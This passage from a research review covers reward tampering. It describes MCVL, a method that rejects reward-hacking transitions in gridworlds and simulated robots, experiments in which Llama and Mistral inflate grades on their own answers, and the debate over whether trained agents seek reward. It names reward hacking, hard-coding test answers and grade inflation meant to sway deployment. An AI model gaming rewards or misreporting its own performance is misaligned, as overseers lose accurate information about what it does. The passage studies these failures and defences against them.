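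Most of the gridworlds use $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, so an error of 0.05 per step in the reward model contributes up to 0.79 to $\epsilon$. The $2\epsilon$ margin is then about 1.6 before counting any error in the value function. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, since the same errors affect both scores and partly cancel.

The guarantee also covers only one transition at a time, so a series of accepted transitions could each lower the true return by up to $2\epsilon$. To save time, MCVL accepts transitions without a check when their reward is close to the reward model's prediction, and the guarantee doesn't apply to these.

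### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds, including a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, and on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

| Task | Intended goal | Source of false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | A cell that pays 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without using a forbidden shortcut | No penalty for the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
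| Tomato Watering | Water the tomatoes | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Gather diamonds and avoid rocks | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | A hidden button that pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forwards | A bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving fast |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | A bonus for running fast with the front close to the ground |

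Each agent was trained ten times with different random seeds. The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. In every task, MCVL ended up performing comparably to an agent trained on the true reward, which MCVL never saw. In three gridworlds it reached good performance sooner than that agent, perhaps because it rejected experiences that would have disrupted early learning. An agent that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL didn't succeed just by preventing change.

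A common alternative penalises an agent for moving away from a trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any penalty size would rank the correct policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty worked for any of the ten seeds, because any penalty large enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the correct policy. In Absent Supervisor, some penalty worked for every seed under some versions of the calculation.

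### What the designers had to supply

MCVL needs starting data that contains no hacking. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agent in a version of each task with the false reward removed. In Absent Supervisor, for example, the supervisor was always present, so the agent learned that the shortcut always carried a penalty. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the bonuses. Without starting data, MCVL did no better in Box Moving than the unprotected learner, but 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for all ten seeds.

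Designers can't easily provide such data if they don't know what the hack will be. The method also inherits mistakes in the original reward. For example, a reward model trained on the CoastRunners score would assign value to the boosts the boat collects by circling, so MCVL would accept that behaviour.

MCVL needed even more help in Tomato Watering, where the bucket changes what the agent sees. An agent that predicted its own observations would foresee watered tomatoes and give the bucket a high score. Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes when they scored the two policies, and MCVL failed without it. They compare the agent to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. Hibbard's agent had to learn such a model for itself, and providing it largely assumes away the problem of corrupted sensors. The sensor faults in Ant and HalfCheetah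 are easier to handle because the experiment models them as bonuses added to the reward.

All the main experiments used the environment's true dynamics to run the two policies. In one further test on Box Moving, a model learned from 50 episodes of random exploration worked equally well, but that task doesn't involve false observations.

### How much the check contributed

Opryshko and colleagues also trained agents that accepted every transition but kept the reward model fixed after initial training. In five of the seven tasks, these agents matched the agent trained on the true reward. For those tasks, a fixed reward model learned from clean data was enough, much as a correct fixed utility function would be.

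Checking transitions showed its clearest benefit in Absent Supervisor, where agents with a fixed reward model performed far worse than MCVL. They also did badly in Tomato Watering, but that comparison is unfair because they didn't have the model of the real tomatoes. In one of the ten Ant runs, the agent found errors in its fixed reward model, and the agent's predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

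Other variants show why the forecast matters. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent hacking, because the value function and reward model already favoured the hack by the time the policy changed. Replacing the reward in rejected transitions with a large penalty worked less well than discarding them. The stored penalties kept the hack from appearing in later forecasts, so the check couldn't detect it.

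MCVL became less reliable when the task looked different from the starting data. In Absent Supervisor, it missed more harmful transitions when the number of supervisors increased from one to ten, even though this changed only the appearance of the grid. Removing two walls had a similar effect. Early versions also failed when the scored runs were too short, because a policy that stood still and collected false reward could score higher than one that had to cross several poor states first. In Rocks and Diamonds, scoring from the current position didn't work after the agent had pushed a rock into the goal area, because neither policy could remove it. The researchers scored from the start of the episode instead.

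On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner. Each check requires thousands of training steps on two copies of the networks, and the extra computation would be a serious drawback for a much larger system.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler form of tampering. They trained the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded its answer but received an external score as its reward. In the control condition, it received the external score and gave no grade.

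A model that grades its own answers can get the full reward by writing "1" after any answer. Africa and Ting prove that a reward maximiser with such an option prefers it to any honest work that earns less.

When Llama's own grades set its reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Llama's average grade for summaries exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the difference comes from the link between grade and reward.

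The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The external score for summaries measures overlap with a reference text, but a good summary can use different words. Part of the 0.55 gap may therefore come from the strict measure rather than overconfidence. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks, since the gap for film reviews was only about 0.20. But the gap can't exceed 1 minus the external score, so a model that classifies most reviews correctly has little room to inflate its grade.

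Mistral still scored 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model that tampers can still do the task. The experiment shows that much of the inflation goes away when reward doesn't depend on the grade. It doesn't test a design that has to learn from corruptible feedback, because the models couldn't alter the external score.

### A reward that isn't worth chasing

Africa and Ting's models had an incentive to tamper. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied an agent whose best plan was still to finish its task. The agent moved through small grids where it had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It also had three needs, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, which grew over time and which it could relieve by exploring, picking up objects and opening doors. Its extra reward at each step was the fall in

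$$D=h_1^2+h_2^2+h_3^2.$$

These rewards add up to the starting value of $D$ minus its final value. Each need started at 0.5, so the agent could earn at most $3\times0.5^2=0.75$ from them in an episode. Metoyer then added a button that set all three needs to zero.

An agent that never finished the task could earn at most 0.75 in total. On each of 200 sampled layouts, a plan that pressed the button once or twice and then reached the goal earned at least 1.46. Yet agents with the button learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, agents with the button succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

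When needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button less often than a random policy would, so they hadn't become obsessed with it. Their behaviour stayed almost random, but it kept their needs low and earned over 90% of the 0.75. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from the button obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal, but didn't test this. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only three.

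A proof that the best plan completes the task therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find that plan. This experiment used one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, so other learners might do better. Metoyer wrote down predictions for most of the experiments before running them, although the only evidence of the timing is the project's own records. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 failed. The comparison of returns came afterwards.

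### Do trained agents seek reward?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training generally doesn't produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for eating pizza may come to want pizza, but it has no particular reason to want the reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A 2023 note limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, such as PPO, which Metoyer used, and REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting used.

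Critics think this limit excludes too much. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Programs such as AlphaZero, which search for moves that lead to a win, are an obvious example. Part of the dispute comes from using "target" in two senses. A training algorithm changes a network so that it gets more reward, but the resulting network may not aim at reward or even represent it.

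The ordinary reward maximiser in REALab fits Turner's definition, since it ignored the apples and went to the blocks. But it used a form of Q-learning, which Turner's essay doesn't cover. The policy-gradient agent with ordinary approval is a fairer test. It tampered when it came across a block, which suggests that training can reinforce tampering once an agent has found it by chance. It didn't seek out blocks, but it had little incentive to do so under its objective.

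Llama may have inflated grades because it learned to seek reward, or only because training reinforced writing high grades. Researchers could test this by telling a trained model that low grades now earn more reward and seeing whether it switches to low grades before any further training. Africa and Ting didn't run this test. Metoyer's agents are poor examples of reward seekers, since they earned less than half the reward available.

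Tampering that spreads to new situations would be stronger evidence, because a learned habit explains it less easily. Metoyer cites a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, in which language models trained on tasks they could game sometimes later tampered with their own reward. Defenders of Turner's view reply that most reported reward hacking by language models is unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to a software test directly into the program. A model can do this without having reward as its goal.

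Even if Turner is right, a model may have other reasons to tamper. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if those grades have no effect on its reward.
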